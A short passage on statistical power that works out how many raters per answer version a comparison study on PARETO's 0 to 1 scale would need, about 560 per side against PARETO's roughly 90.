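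Such a study would have to be large. For two versions of an answer, the number of people needed per side for each version is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the smallest gap worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. On PARETO's scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a gap of 0.05 would require about 560 people per side for each version on each issue, compared with the 90 or so in PARETO. Having each person rate several versions would reduce the number, but reading one version could change how they judge the next.
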